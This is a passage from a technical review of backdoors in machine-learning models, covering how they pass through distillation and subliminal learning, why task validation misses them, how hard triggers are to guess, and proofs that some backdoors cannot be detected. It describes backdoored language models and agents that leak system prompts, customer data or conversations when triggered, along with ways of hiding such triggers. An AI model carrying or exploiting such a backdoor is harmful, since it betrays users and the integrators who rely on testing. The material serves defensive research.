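The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from 150 prompt-answer pairs as from the teacher. In those two families, switching to a clean teacher would not protect an integrator whose data already contained such pairs. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that for images, an attacker doesn't even need to supply the answers. The attacker alters pictures so that a clean teacher gives them the attacker's label, and the student learns the backdoor from those labeled pictures.

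The Qwen student's learning of the backdoor did depend on its teacher, mostly on the teacher's text. Training on the teacher's answers without its probabilities gave a selectivity of 0.40. The planted refusals were identical in both datasets, so the increase from 0.01 came from the other 2,850 answers, which were unrelated to the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student learns a related model's writing more easily than human writing, leaving more capacity for the poisoned examples.

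The teacher mattered more when the trigger appeared at random points in the prompt. The Gemma student's selectivity was 0.54 with a teacher and 0.10 without one. Removing every triggered prompt brought selectivity to within 0.004 of zero in all three families.

### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a student model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the typical experiment, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those lists sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

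*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can pass to a student model through distillation. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The students started from the same base model and trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 lists of numbers. After training, they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none of the others. The rate for prompts with a female name ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across individual students.

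Training on text alone also worked, but it took 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. French answers first appeared after about 3.4 million training examples, which may be why Mansurov and colleagues found nothing with 3,000 lists.

Dubiński and colleagues tested conditions that favoured transfer. For the main result, they kept only the half of the teacher's answers most characteristic of it, which an integrator would have no reason to do. They also trained only a low-rank correction to certain layers, which strengthened the effect in several of their experiments. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that traits can still pass under full fine-tuning, which trains all the student's weights.

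Subliminal learning seems to require that teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while that of a student from another family, Nemotron, went from 9.8% to 9.5%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns to add a fixed set of numbers to its internal values, approximating the change that produces the trait in the teacher. Those numbers would mean something different inside another model. This explanation may not cover every trait, since Dubiński and colleagues found that no single addition of this kind fully reproduced the letter-counting skill.

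When an integrator distils a large model into a smaller one, the two usually have different base models, so a backdoor is less likely to pass by this route. The route matters more when a developer uses one version of a model to produce training data for the next.

### Dormant in the teacher, active in the student

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) extends adaptation-activated backdoors to distillation. The trigger has no effect on the released teacher but works on a student distilled from it on clean data, so a backdoor scan of the teacher may find nothing.

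The supplier prepares for distillation much as it would for fine-tuning, by simulating it. It trains a stand-in student on the teacher's outputs and adjusts the teacher based on how that student responds to the trigger. Simply extending earlier attacks did not work, so the simulation appears to be necessary. An integrator has to test the student as well as the teacher.

### When distillation weakens, passes on or reshapes a backdoor

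Distillation is most likely to weaken a backdoor when the trigger is rare, no prompt contains it, and the student trains only on the teacher's text. Subliminal transfer is also unlikely when the student and teacher have different base models. The backdoor is more likely to pass when the student trains on the teacher's output probabilities and the prompts contain the trigger or its individual words.

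Distillation can also give the student a backdoor that responds to more inputs than the teacher's. In the experiments by Sumit and colleagues with randomly placed triggers, Gemma teachers refused 14% of prompts with a control string, and their students refused 26%. The students still refused 79% of prompts with the real trigger. An online forum post, *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, describes a more extreme case, in which the student showed a weak form of the planted behaviour without any trigger.

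The student's backdoor may also activate in fewer situations than the teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% of those with it at the end. Someone who tested these students only with the trigger in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

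The planted response can also change during distillation. Mansurov and colleagues' students refused in their own words, so a search for the teacher's exact sentence gave an attack success rate of 0% for every student, including one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. Some students made up a reason, such as that the trigger was not a valid word in a database query. A reviewer could easily mistake such an answer for a sensible response to a typo.

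## Why does validation on the integrator's own task data miss it?

Validation on task data usually misses an inherited backdoor because the test inputs don't contain the trigger, and without the trigger a well-made backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one. More test inputs of the same kind barely help. Ordinary testing does catch some backdoors, mostly those that also activate on inputs without the trigger or that damage the model's other abilities.

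### What a test without the trigger can measure

If two versions of a classifier, one built on a clean checkpoint and the other on a backdoored one, give the same output on every input the test data could contain, they will have the same accuracy, the same errors in each class, and the same score on any other metric calculated from those outputs. The integrator therefore can't use these metrics to determine which version it has.

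Suppose the two versions differ on a small share, *q*, of possible test inputs. The probability that *n* tests include at least one of those inputs is at most *n* × *q*, the sum of the probabilities for each test. With 10,000 tests and a *q* of one in a billion, that is at most 1 in 100,000. The integrator would need about 693 million independent tests for an even chance of including one of those inputs.

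Validation might miss the backdoor even if a test input contains the trigger. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 tests, and an integrator that reads only the total won't notice one more. If the attacker invented the trigger, such as a sticker with an unusual pattern, the validation data may not contain it.

Suppose the integrator checks for one failure, stop signs labelled as speed limits, and finds none in 10,000 independent tests on stop signs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.03%. The integrator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000, but only for stop signs collected in the same way as the test photographs. This limit doesn't apply to an attack, because the attacker chooses the input.

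The failure rate in use depends on how often the trigger appears:

failure rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Here *r* is the share of inputs that carry the trigger, *a* is the attack success rate and *f* is the false trigger rate. In a test without triggers, *r* is zero, so the test measures only *f*. With an *f* of 0.01% and an *a* of 95%, the integrator would see about one failure in 10,000 test inputs. If 1% of inputs carried the trigger after deployment, the failure rate would be 0.96%. An attacker who needs only one misread stop sign would succeed in 95% of attempts.

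### Accuracy the attacker has already protected

Real backdoored models also differ from clean ones on some ordinary inputs, because planting a backdoor changes weights that the model uses for everything else. But attackers try to limit the damage, as Yao and colleagues did by penalising wrong answers on ordinary photographs. They also compared the accuracy of the integrator's finished classifier with that of one built on a clean checkpoint:

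| Integrator's task | Backdoored checkpoint | Clean checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American traffic signs | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Irises | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Faces | 91.8% | 97.4% |

The backdoored checkpoint produced a slightly better classifier on the first three tasks but a clearly worse one on faces, where accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%. Planting the backdoor one layer later raised accuracy on faces to 94.0%.

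An integrator that saw only the 91.8% would have little reason to worry, because face recognition is hard, some photographs are poor, and it wouldn't know that a clean checkpoint would have reached 97.4%. To discover the gap, it needs the clean checkpoint, which it could have obtained here because Yao and colleagues started from a public face-recognition network. An integrator that gets a model from a republisher can often download the original and build a second classifier for comparison. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to download.

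Whether the integrator notices a gap in accuracy also depends on its size. If the integrator tests each face classifier on 1,000 photographs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one percentage point, so a gap of 5.6 points would stand out. At 90% accuracy, the integrator would need about 29,000 photographs per classifier to distinguish a half-point gap from chance with reasonable confidence, or fewer if both classifiers were tested on the same photographs. Even a confirmed gap doesn't prove tampering, because ordinary differences in training also change accuracy.

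A backdoored model can even look like an improvement. In one experiment, Boisvert and colleagues trained a customer-service agent on records from a simulated shop that an attacker had tampered with. After training, the model completed 43.8% of its tasks, up from 22.6%, and leaked customer data every time the trigger was present. If a supplier released this model, an integrator comparing it with the original by task success would choose the backdoored one.

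### Harm that the score does not count

A test can miss a backdoor even when one of its inputs contains the trigger. Suppose a customer asks an agent to change an order, and the agent changes the order but also sends the customer's address to a stranger. The agent will pass a test that checks only whether the order changed.

The type of harm therefore affects how visible a backdoor is. Boisvert and colleagues also built a web-browsing agent whose backdoor sent it to the attacker's website instead of leaking data. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks because it couldn't finish its work on the wrong website. In other web experiments with the same share of poisoned training data, agents with a data-leaking backdoor completed 14% to 16% of their tasks. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to choose a harm that lets the task succeed.

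*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that makes a language model leak its system prompt, the instructions that a company gives the model and usually keeps hidden from users. The trigger is the length of the input. A language model needs information about the position of each word to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and it can learn to respond to length from the same information. The attacker doesn't need to insert a strange word or symbol, so someone reading the input would see nothing wrong with it.

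In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. It learned the general rule and revealed prompts it had never seen in training. The researchers then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic, as an integrator might. The resulting classifier scored 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean model, but it still revealed the system prompt in about 40% of cases when the input was long enough.

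Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model leaks secrets, and a laboratory test might not include the confidential prompt at all. But validation could still reveal this backdoor, because a classifier that prints its instructions instead of a topic has got the article wrong. The 91.55% presumably leaves out such errors, since Wen and colleagues define clean accuracy as accuracy on inputs that do *not* meet the length condition. If a fifth of an integrator's test articles were long enough and 40% of those caused a leak, accuracy would fall by about 7 points, which the integrator would probably notice. The backdoor stays hidden only if the test articles are mostly short.

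Validation can easily miss a backdoor in a chatbot, because integrators often test single questions while customers have long conversations. In a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, the backdoor made the model try to email the conversation to an attacker once the conversation grew long enough.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Share with a correct leak |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% |
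| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75.0% |

No attacker has to send anything to this system after deployment. Ordinary customers set off the backdoor by continuing to talk, and a test made up of short exchanges would almost never show it. (The researchers call this a proof of concept, since a real leak would also require software that sends the email without asking anyone.)

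### Guessing the trigger

An integrator might add possible triggers to its test inputs, but there are far too many to try. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). With exactly 32,000 tokens and 1,000 tests per second, trying every string once would take this long:

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time to try them all |
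|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 3 tokens | 33 trillion | 1,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | 1 trillion years |

Image triggers are even harder to guess. A patch of only 4 by 4 pixels, with 16.8 million possible colours for each pixel, has about 10¹¹⁵ possible patterns, and the tester would also have to find the right position for it.

Some triggers are writing styles or subjects rather than fixed strings. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of about 800 backdoored language models for testing defences. In some of them, requests in young people's slang trigger the backdoor, while others become negative whenever a particular famous person comes up. A tester working through a list of odd words would miss the slang, and would find the famous person only by asking about them and noticing the tone of the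 answer.

Letting the model produce its own test inputs doesn't solve the problem either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts showing an obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers had the model generate 512 pieces of text without any prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it wasn't obsessive enough to trigger the backdoor.

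### Near misses

The table overestimates the difficulty because it assumes that only the exact trigger works. Many backdoors also respond to parts or variations of the trigger, so a tester can expose them without finding the exact string.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often backdoors with a five-token trigger responded to only part of it. For each number of tokens from zero to five, they tested 100 random selections from the trigger. In the smallest model, from Google's Gemma family, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

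This changes the estimate enormously. If any three of the five tokens work in any order, there are 60 successful three-token strings. A tester guessing at random, at 1,000 guesses per second, would need about 17 years on average to find one. If a single token is enough, the tester can try the entire vocabulary in 32 seconds. (These times assume that the backdoor responds every time. If it responds half the time, the tester should try each string with several prompts.)

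The correction doesn't apply equally to every backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words from the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position made little difference. But in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), one word from a three-word trigger worked on only 20.9% of film reviews, compared with 99.2% for the full phrase.

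A backdoor can also tolerate some changes to its trigger but not others. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) tested a robot-control model with a backdoor that required both a command word in brackets and a second trigger in the robot's state. With both present, the robot failed 67% of the time. Writing the bracketed word in lower case worked just as well, and two other bracketed words worked 48% and 32% of the time. The original word never worked without brackets, so a tester who guessed the word but left out the brackets would have missed the backdoor. Paraphrases and the state trigger alone never worked either.

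The supplier can also make a backdoor more selective by training the model to behave normally on inputs that almost match the trigger. Wen and colleagues' length trigger was initially imprecise, and the model revealed its prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens, four below the intended threshold. In a related experiment, they added more examples with normal answers at lengths just outside the trigger range. This reduced unintended activations outside the range but made the backdoor somewhat less reliable within it.

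Guessing a trigger works best when the tester already knows a lot about the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on roughly 150 prompts, or around 3.6 million tests per model. Ranking the candidates by how often they produced the harmful behaviour identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers knew which behaviour to look for and where in the prompt to put each candidate, and they had included the real trigger in the list. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an integrator would think to try the trigger in the first place.

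In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an online post about the same benchmark, Hughes and colleagues report that many tokens they had not planted as triggers also made the models comply with harmful requests. In one Qwen model, the real trigger was only in the middle of the ranking. An integrator could therefore learn that something was wrong with such a model without finding the trigger, but it would have to test for harmful compliance. A company validating a news classifier would probably test only whether it assigned the right topics.

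### False triggers

Backdoors that respond to ordinary inputs are much easier to catch. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured false trigger rates for language-model agents with a backdoor that leaked data through their tools. It used combinations of one to five words as triggers and tested each configuration on 5,000 general queries. Across the three models, the false trigger rate was 0.8% to 1.2% with one word, 0.2% to 0.3% with two, and 0.1% with five. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every configuration, and the models' scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

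Here the arithmetic favours the integrator. These are the chances of seeing at least one false trigger in a set of independent tests:

| False trigger rate | 300 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.3% | 59% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |

Even the five-word trigger would probably appear at least once in a few thousand ordinary queries. To catch it, the integrator would have to record what the agent did with its tools, not just read its answers, and then investigate a leak that happened once or twice. The integrator's customers might also use the trigger words more or less often than people do in general queries, which would raise or lower the rate.

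Some backdoors are much less selective than this, including those in the distillation teachers that refused about half of all prompts containing an unrelated odd string. But few ordinary customers type odd strings, so even these backdoors may rarely activate on the integrator's test data.

### Strange results on unrelated tasks

A supplier who plants a backdoor for one task may cause visible problems in another. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that introduced NeuBA) call these problems backdoor complications. They planted backdoors in four language models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) for either judging film reviews or sorting news by topic. The triggers were ordinary words, including a politician's surname and the name of a social network, which an attacker might choose to influence how a system treats that person or company.

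They then removed the output layer, as a supplier releasing a general-purpose model would, and trained new output layers for unrelated tasks with the rest of the model frozen. For each task, they compared the labels on ordinary texts with those on the same texts after replacing the first word with the trigger.

Many of the triggered texts were assigned to a single class. In one test, the integrator's task was to sort encyclopedia descriptions into 14 classes. A backdoor meant to make film reviews negative caused the classifier to label 99.88% of descriptions "animal" when they contained the trigger, compared with 6.09% without it. When the supplier's task was news and the target label was "business", the classifier labeled every triggered description "company". That pairing makes sense, but others did not, such as "animal" for a backdoor targeting science and technology news.

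They measured the size of the effect with

*D* = sum over all labels of *P* · log(*P* / *Q*)

where *P* is the share of triggered texts that received a label and *Q* is the share of ordinary texts that did. If the trigger makes no difference to the shares, *D* is zero. In the "animal" example, almost all of *P* is in a class where *Q* is 0.0609. The sum is therefore close to log(1/0.0609), or 2.80, and the reported value is 2.79.

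Validation can reveal a backdoor's triggered behavior only if the test data contains the trigger. Some triggers, such as a politician's surname, might occur there. Suppose the surname appears in 100 of 10,000 test articles, and the classifier labels all 100 "sports" when only ten are about sports. The 90 errors reduce overall accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, which is easy to miss. An integrator that grouped its results by the names in each article would see that every article containing the surname was labeled "sports".

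The effect might be weaker in practice because Zhang and colleagues put the trigger in a fixed position, whereas a name can appear anywhere in a real article. Full fine-tuning might also weaken an effect that persists in a frozen model.

A supplier can also prevent most complications. Zhang and colleagues trained the backdoor alongside four other text tasks, whose examples contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. The model learned to ignore the trigger except in the task the attacker was targeting. They then tested ten tasks not used in this training. For BERT on product descriptions, *D* fell from 0.964 to 0.001, while the film-review backdoor still worked 99.75% of the time.

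The method didn't always work so well. For GPT-2 on a task about suicidal posts, *D* fell only from 0.605 to 0.436, and with the news backdoors *D* occasionally rose. The supplier also had to poison more of its training data, since the backdoor became unreliable when 3% or less of the data was poisoned. But the supplier controls that data, so it can easily poison more of it.

### Lost abilities

Planting a backdoor sometimes damages a model badly enough for ordinary testing to reveal the damage, as with the 30-billion-weight coding agent that lost about four fifths of its benchmark score. The loss can also be specific to one ability. In the model Wen and colleagues examined most closely, their length-triggered backdoors reduced accuracy by less than a point on news topics but by 5.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

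Hughes and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared their backdoored models with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Accuracy barely changed on three standard benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the change ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. An integrator might investigate a fall but would be unlikely to question a ten-point gain. To see either change, it would have to run TruthfulQA on both the supplied model and a trustworthy version.

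Attackers face a trade-off, because the triggers least likely to occur by accident can be the hardest to teach. Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger made of natural-sounding text with a random-looking string of the same length, 100 tokens. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the natural trigger worked 98.2% of the time and the random one 8.4%. Poisoning 25% raised the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. A supplier who poisons enough data to teach a random trigger may therefore produce a model that an integrator would reject for poor performance. The natural-sounding trigger avoided that problem, and an attacker could hide it in a web page's accessibility text, which the agent would read but a human visitor would not see.

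### Which backdoors task validation can catch

Task validation is good at catching backdoors that cause visible errors on ordinary inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, an integrator needs about 3/*f* tests, where *f* is the false trigger rate. That is 3,000 tests for a rate of 0.1%, or 300,000 for 0.001%. Task validation can also catch a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally in the task, provided the integrator examines the errors instead of just counting them.

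Several other kinds are within reach if the integrator changes what it tests:

| Backdoor | What the integrator would have to add |
|---|---|
| Lowers clean accuracy | The same test on a classifier built from a clean checkpoint |
| Leaks data while completing the task | Triggered inputs, and a record of everything the agent does |
| Responds to long inputs | Tests at many lengths, including long conversations |
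| Damages unrelated abilities | Tests beyond the integrator's task, compared with a clean model |

A backdoor is easier to find when the tester knows what kind of trigger to look for. For example, Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who suspected a length trigger could give the model similar texts of different lengths and watch for a sudden change in behaviour. None of the three existing defences they tested was designed to look for length triggers. Only one gave any warning, and only when the text it added to each input happened to push the input past the length threshold.

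Task validation can't reliably catch a backdoor that preserves accuracy on clean inputs and responds only to a trigger the integrator hasn't guessed. Testing another 10,000 ordinary inputs would give a better estimate of how the system handles such inputs, but it wouldn't show what happens when an attacker supplies the trigger.

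## Is detection impossible in principle?

Some backdoors are impossible to detect if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A supplier can add to any model a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by querying the model. In some simple networks, a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who reads every weight. A supplier who only poisons training data has less power, because the trigger rule can be no harder to learn than it was to plant.

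The proofs concern three different tasks:

- *Detecting* a backdoor means deciding whether a model has one.
- *Eliciting* it means finding an input that sets it off.
- *Reconstructing* it means working out the rule that separates triggers from other inputs.

A tester can elicit a backdoor without knowing everything that triggers it. For example, they might photograph a stop sign with a sticker on it and see that the model classifies it as a speed limit sign, without knowing which other stickers would work. A tester can also detect a backdoor by finding a suspicious structure in the weights, yet not know how to activate it.

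The proofs also assume an *efficient* tester, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key. Trying every key is not efficient, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible keys.

### A signature hidden in the input

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside firm. The firm plants a backdoor and then sells applicants instructions for changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

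Their backdoor uses a *digital signature*, the tool that lets a software publisher prove an update is genuine. The publisher generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key lets it sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

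The supplier treats each input as three parts: a single binary digit *y*, which encodes the answer the attacker wants, a string σ that may or may not be a signature, and the rest of the input, *w*. If *h* is the original model, the altered model *h*′ works like this:

*h*′(*w*, *y*, σ) = the answer encoded by *y*, if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*)

*h*′(*w*, *y*, σ) = *h*(*w*, *y*, σ), otherwise

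The altered model contains only the public key. To attack, the supplier chooses *y*, signs (*w*, *y*) with the private key and writes the signature and *y* into the input. A photograph contains millions of colour values, so the supplier could store a 512-bit signature and the one-bit *y* in the last bits of 513 of them without a visible change.

To tell *h*′ from *h* by querying, a tester would need at least one query on which the two models give different answers. The models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the tester would have to forge one, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. This argument also covers tests that an expert designs, unlike the sampling bound for validation data, which applies to inputs drawn at random. It requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they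 do, but most of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

A tester who has the weights has a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the part of the network that checks signatures, so the tester might find it by examining the network's structure. The tester still could not create an input that triggers the backdoor, because the private key is not in the model, and capturing some triggered inputs would not help to make new ones.

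The attack requires precise control over the input, because a camera or a compressed image format would normally change the last digits and invalidate the signature. However, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some noise.

### A backdoor hidden from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result, for a much narrower class of models. The main example is *random Fourier features*, an older method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes, and training sets only the output weights. The network's answer is the sign, positive or negative, of

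sum over all *i* of *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the input, *g*ᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, *b*ᵢ is a random offset and *w*ᵢ is a trained output weight.

A dishonest supplier picks a secret list of numbers, *s*, then draws each *g*ᵢ so that the inner product *g*ᵢ · *s* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, plus whole turns that make no difference. For example, if *g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If *g*ᵢ · *s* is 3.5, adding *s* raises the total to 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term changes sign in this way, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

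The *g*ᵢ look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without *s*. Telling the two apart means solving *continuous learning with errors*, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof assumes that at least one of two such lattice problems is too hard even for a quantum computer.

That assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the algebraic structure of some lattices, and Anthropic found no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. The backdoor proof relies on problems on arbitrary lattices being hard, so an attack on structured lattices does not undermine it.

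The supplier tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could specify the training data and the program, require proof that the supplier ran that exact program, and still receive a backdoored model unless someone also certified the source of randomness. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) documents a working version of the attack built using only standard numerical libraries.

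With this backdoor, the attacker adds the same *s* to every input, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find *s* and reuse the backdoor. The signature version does not have this weakness.

The larger limitation is that integrators download networks with many trained layers, while the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, which uses a more common type of layer, is for networks with one random hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the proof does not extend to pretrained models. First, honest random weights follow a known distribution, so "looks honest" has an exact meaning, but no formula describes the weights of a pretrained model. Second, the planted signal in a deep network also has to pass through the later layers.

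*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern, deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to general networks, provided that honest suppliers also *obfuscate* their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof uses a strong form of obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

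The supplier adds a check to the model that expands a short string from the input into one twice as long, using a public procedure whose results look random, and compares the result with a stored number. In the backdoored model, the stored number is made by expanding a secret string, so the attacker can pass the check. A hypothetical harmless model stores a truly random number instead. If the short string has 128 bits and the stored number 256, the chance that any input could pass is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The harmless model therefore almost certainly behaves exactly like the original, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The backdoored model differs from the harmless one only in its stored number, which also looks random, so an efficient tester cannot tell the backdoored model from the original.

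This is currently a weak threat to integrators. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical, and an obfuscated checkpoint would stand out among ordinary ones. The result would matter more if suppliers began routinely obfuscating models to protect trade secrets.

### Backdoors built into a transformer

Nearly all the language models that integrators download are transformers, a type of network with many layers. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights instead of training the backdoor in, in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024).

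A backdoor can work like a password check. A website can store a scrambled version of a password, scramble whatever the user types and compare the two. Someone who steals the scrambled version can see that a check exists but cannot easily recover the password. Similarly, a tester can follow every calculation in the model and still be unable to produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the construction guarantees that no efficient attacker can elicit the backdoor, even with white-box access, but it is not fully white-box undetectable. Searching for a trigger would therefore fail, whether by trying prompts or by using the weights as a guide, but looking for unusual structure in the weights might succeed.

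### What the proofs say about further training

An integrator also needs to know whether such a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of the signature backdoor do. None of the integrator's inputs contains a valid signature, so the signature-checking part of the network always gives a negative result. If that part ends in a common type of unit that outputs zero for any negative value, its output stays at zero when its weights change slightly. The gradient on clean data is then zero for those weights, so fine-tuning doesn't change them.

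The same paper also proves a more general theorem, that any network can be converted into one that computes exactly the same outputs and that gradient descent does not change. The new network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight in the copies affects at most one vote, and the other two still form a majority. Small changes to the weights that compute the vote do not change the output either. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever data the integrator uses. The converted network is about three times the size of the original and one layer deeper.

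The theorem shows that fine-tuning cannot be guaranteed to remove a backdoor, but a real integrator would probably notice such a network because its loss would never fall during training. The proof also uses units that output only 0 or 1, which developers avoid because gradient descent cannot train them. It does not cover an integrator who replaces the voting layer with a new output layer, or who trains with a penalty on large weights, which changes the weights regardless of the network's outputs. Distillation would probably not pass on the signature backdoor, because no prompt in the integrator's data would contain a valid signature.

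Goldwasser and colleagues' two strongest guarantees, undetectability in the weights and survival under fine-tuning, apply to different backdoors. They left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent. The backdoor they argue does survive fine-tuning may be detectable in the weights.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An integrator might instead let the model run and try to recognise triggered inputs as they come in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this as a game:

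1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, *x*\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but on no more than a small share, ε, of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

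The defender can read the whole function and obtain ordinary inputs with the function's answers. With unlimited computing time, its best chance of succeeding is about 1 − *d* × ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. The *VC dimension*, *d*, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class available to the attacker can label in every possible combination, and ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. If *d* is a million and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion, *d* × ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always succeeds.

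The defender can win by relearning the function many times from small random samples of its answers. A small sample rarely includes an input whose answer the attacker changed, so most of the relearned copies give the original answer on the suspicious input. If the majority disagree with the supplied function, the defender rejects the input.

The general version of this method takes exponential time. It becomes practical when the class of functions is easy to learn from examples, and some classes have faster defences. One such class is decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an honest tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and each question splits the possible inputs in half. About one input in a million reaches any given endpoint that is 20 questions deep, so at most 0.1% of inputs need 20 questions or more. If a backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion,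 the trigger must pass through at least 40 questions across the honest and tampered trees combined, because fewer could not single out so few inputs. It almost always passes through fewer than 20 in the honest tree, so it must pass through more than 20 in the tampered one. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs more than 20 questions.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, assuming one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for functions as general as ordinary computer circuits. The attacker publishes an obfuscated function whose answers look random, and the obfuscation also hides the one answer the attacker changed.

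The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that defence would otherwise be impossible, because nothing would distinguish the honest function from the backdoored one. A real supplier chooses its own trigger, so an integrator can't treat the positive results as a guarantee. The negative result still applies, since a supplier who can choose the trigger is at least as powerful as one who can't.

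### If the supplier only poisons the data

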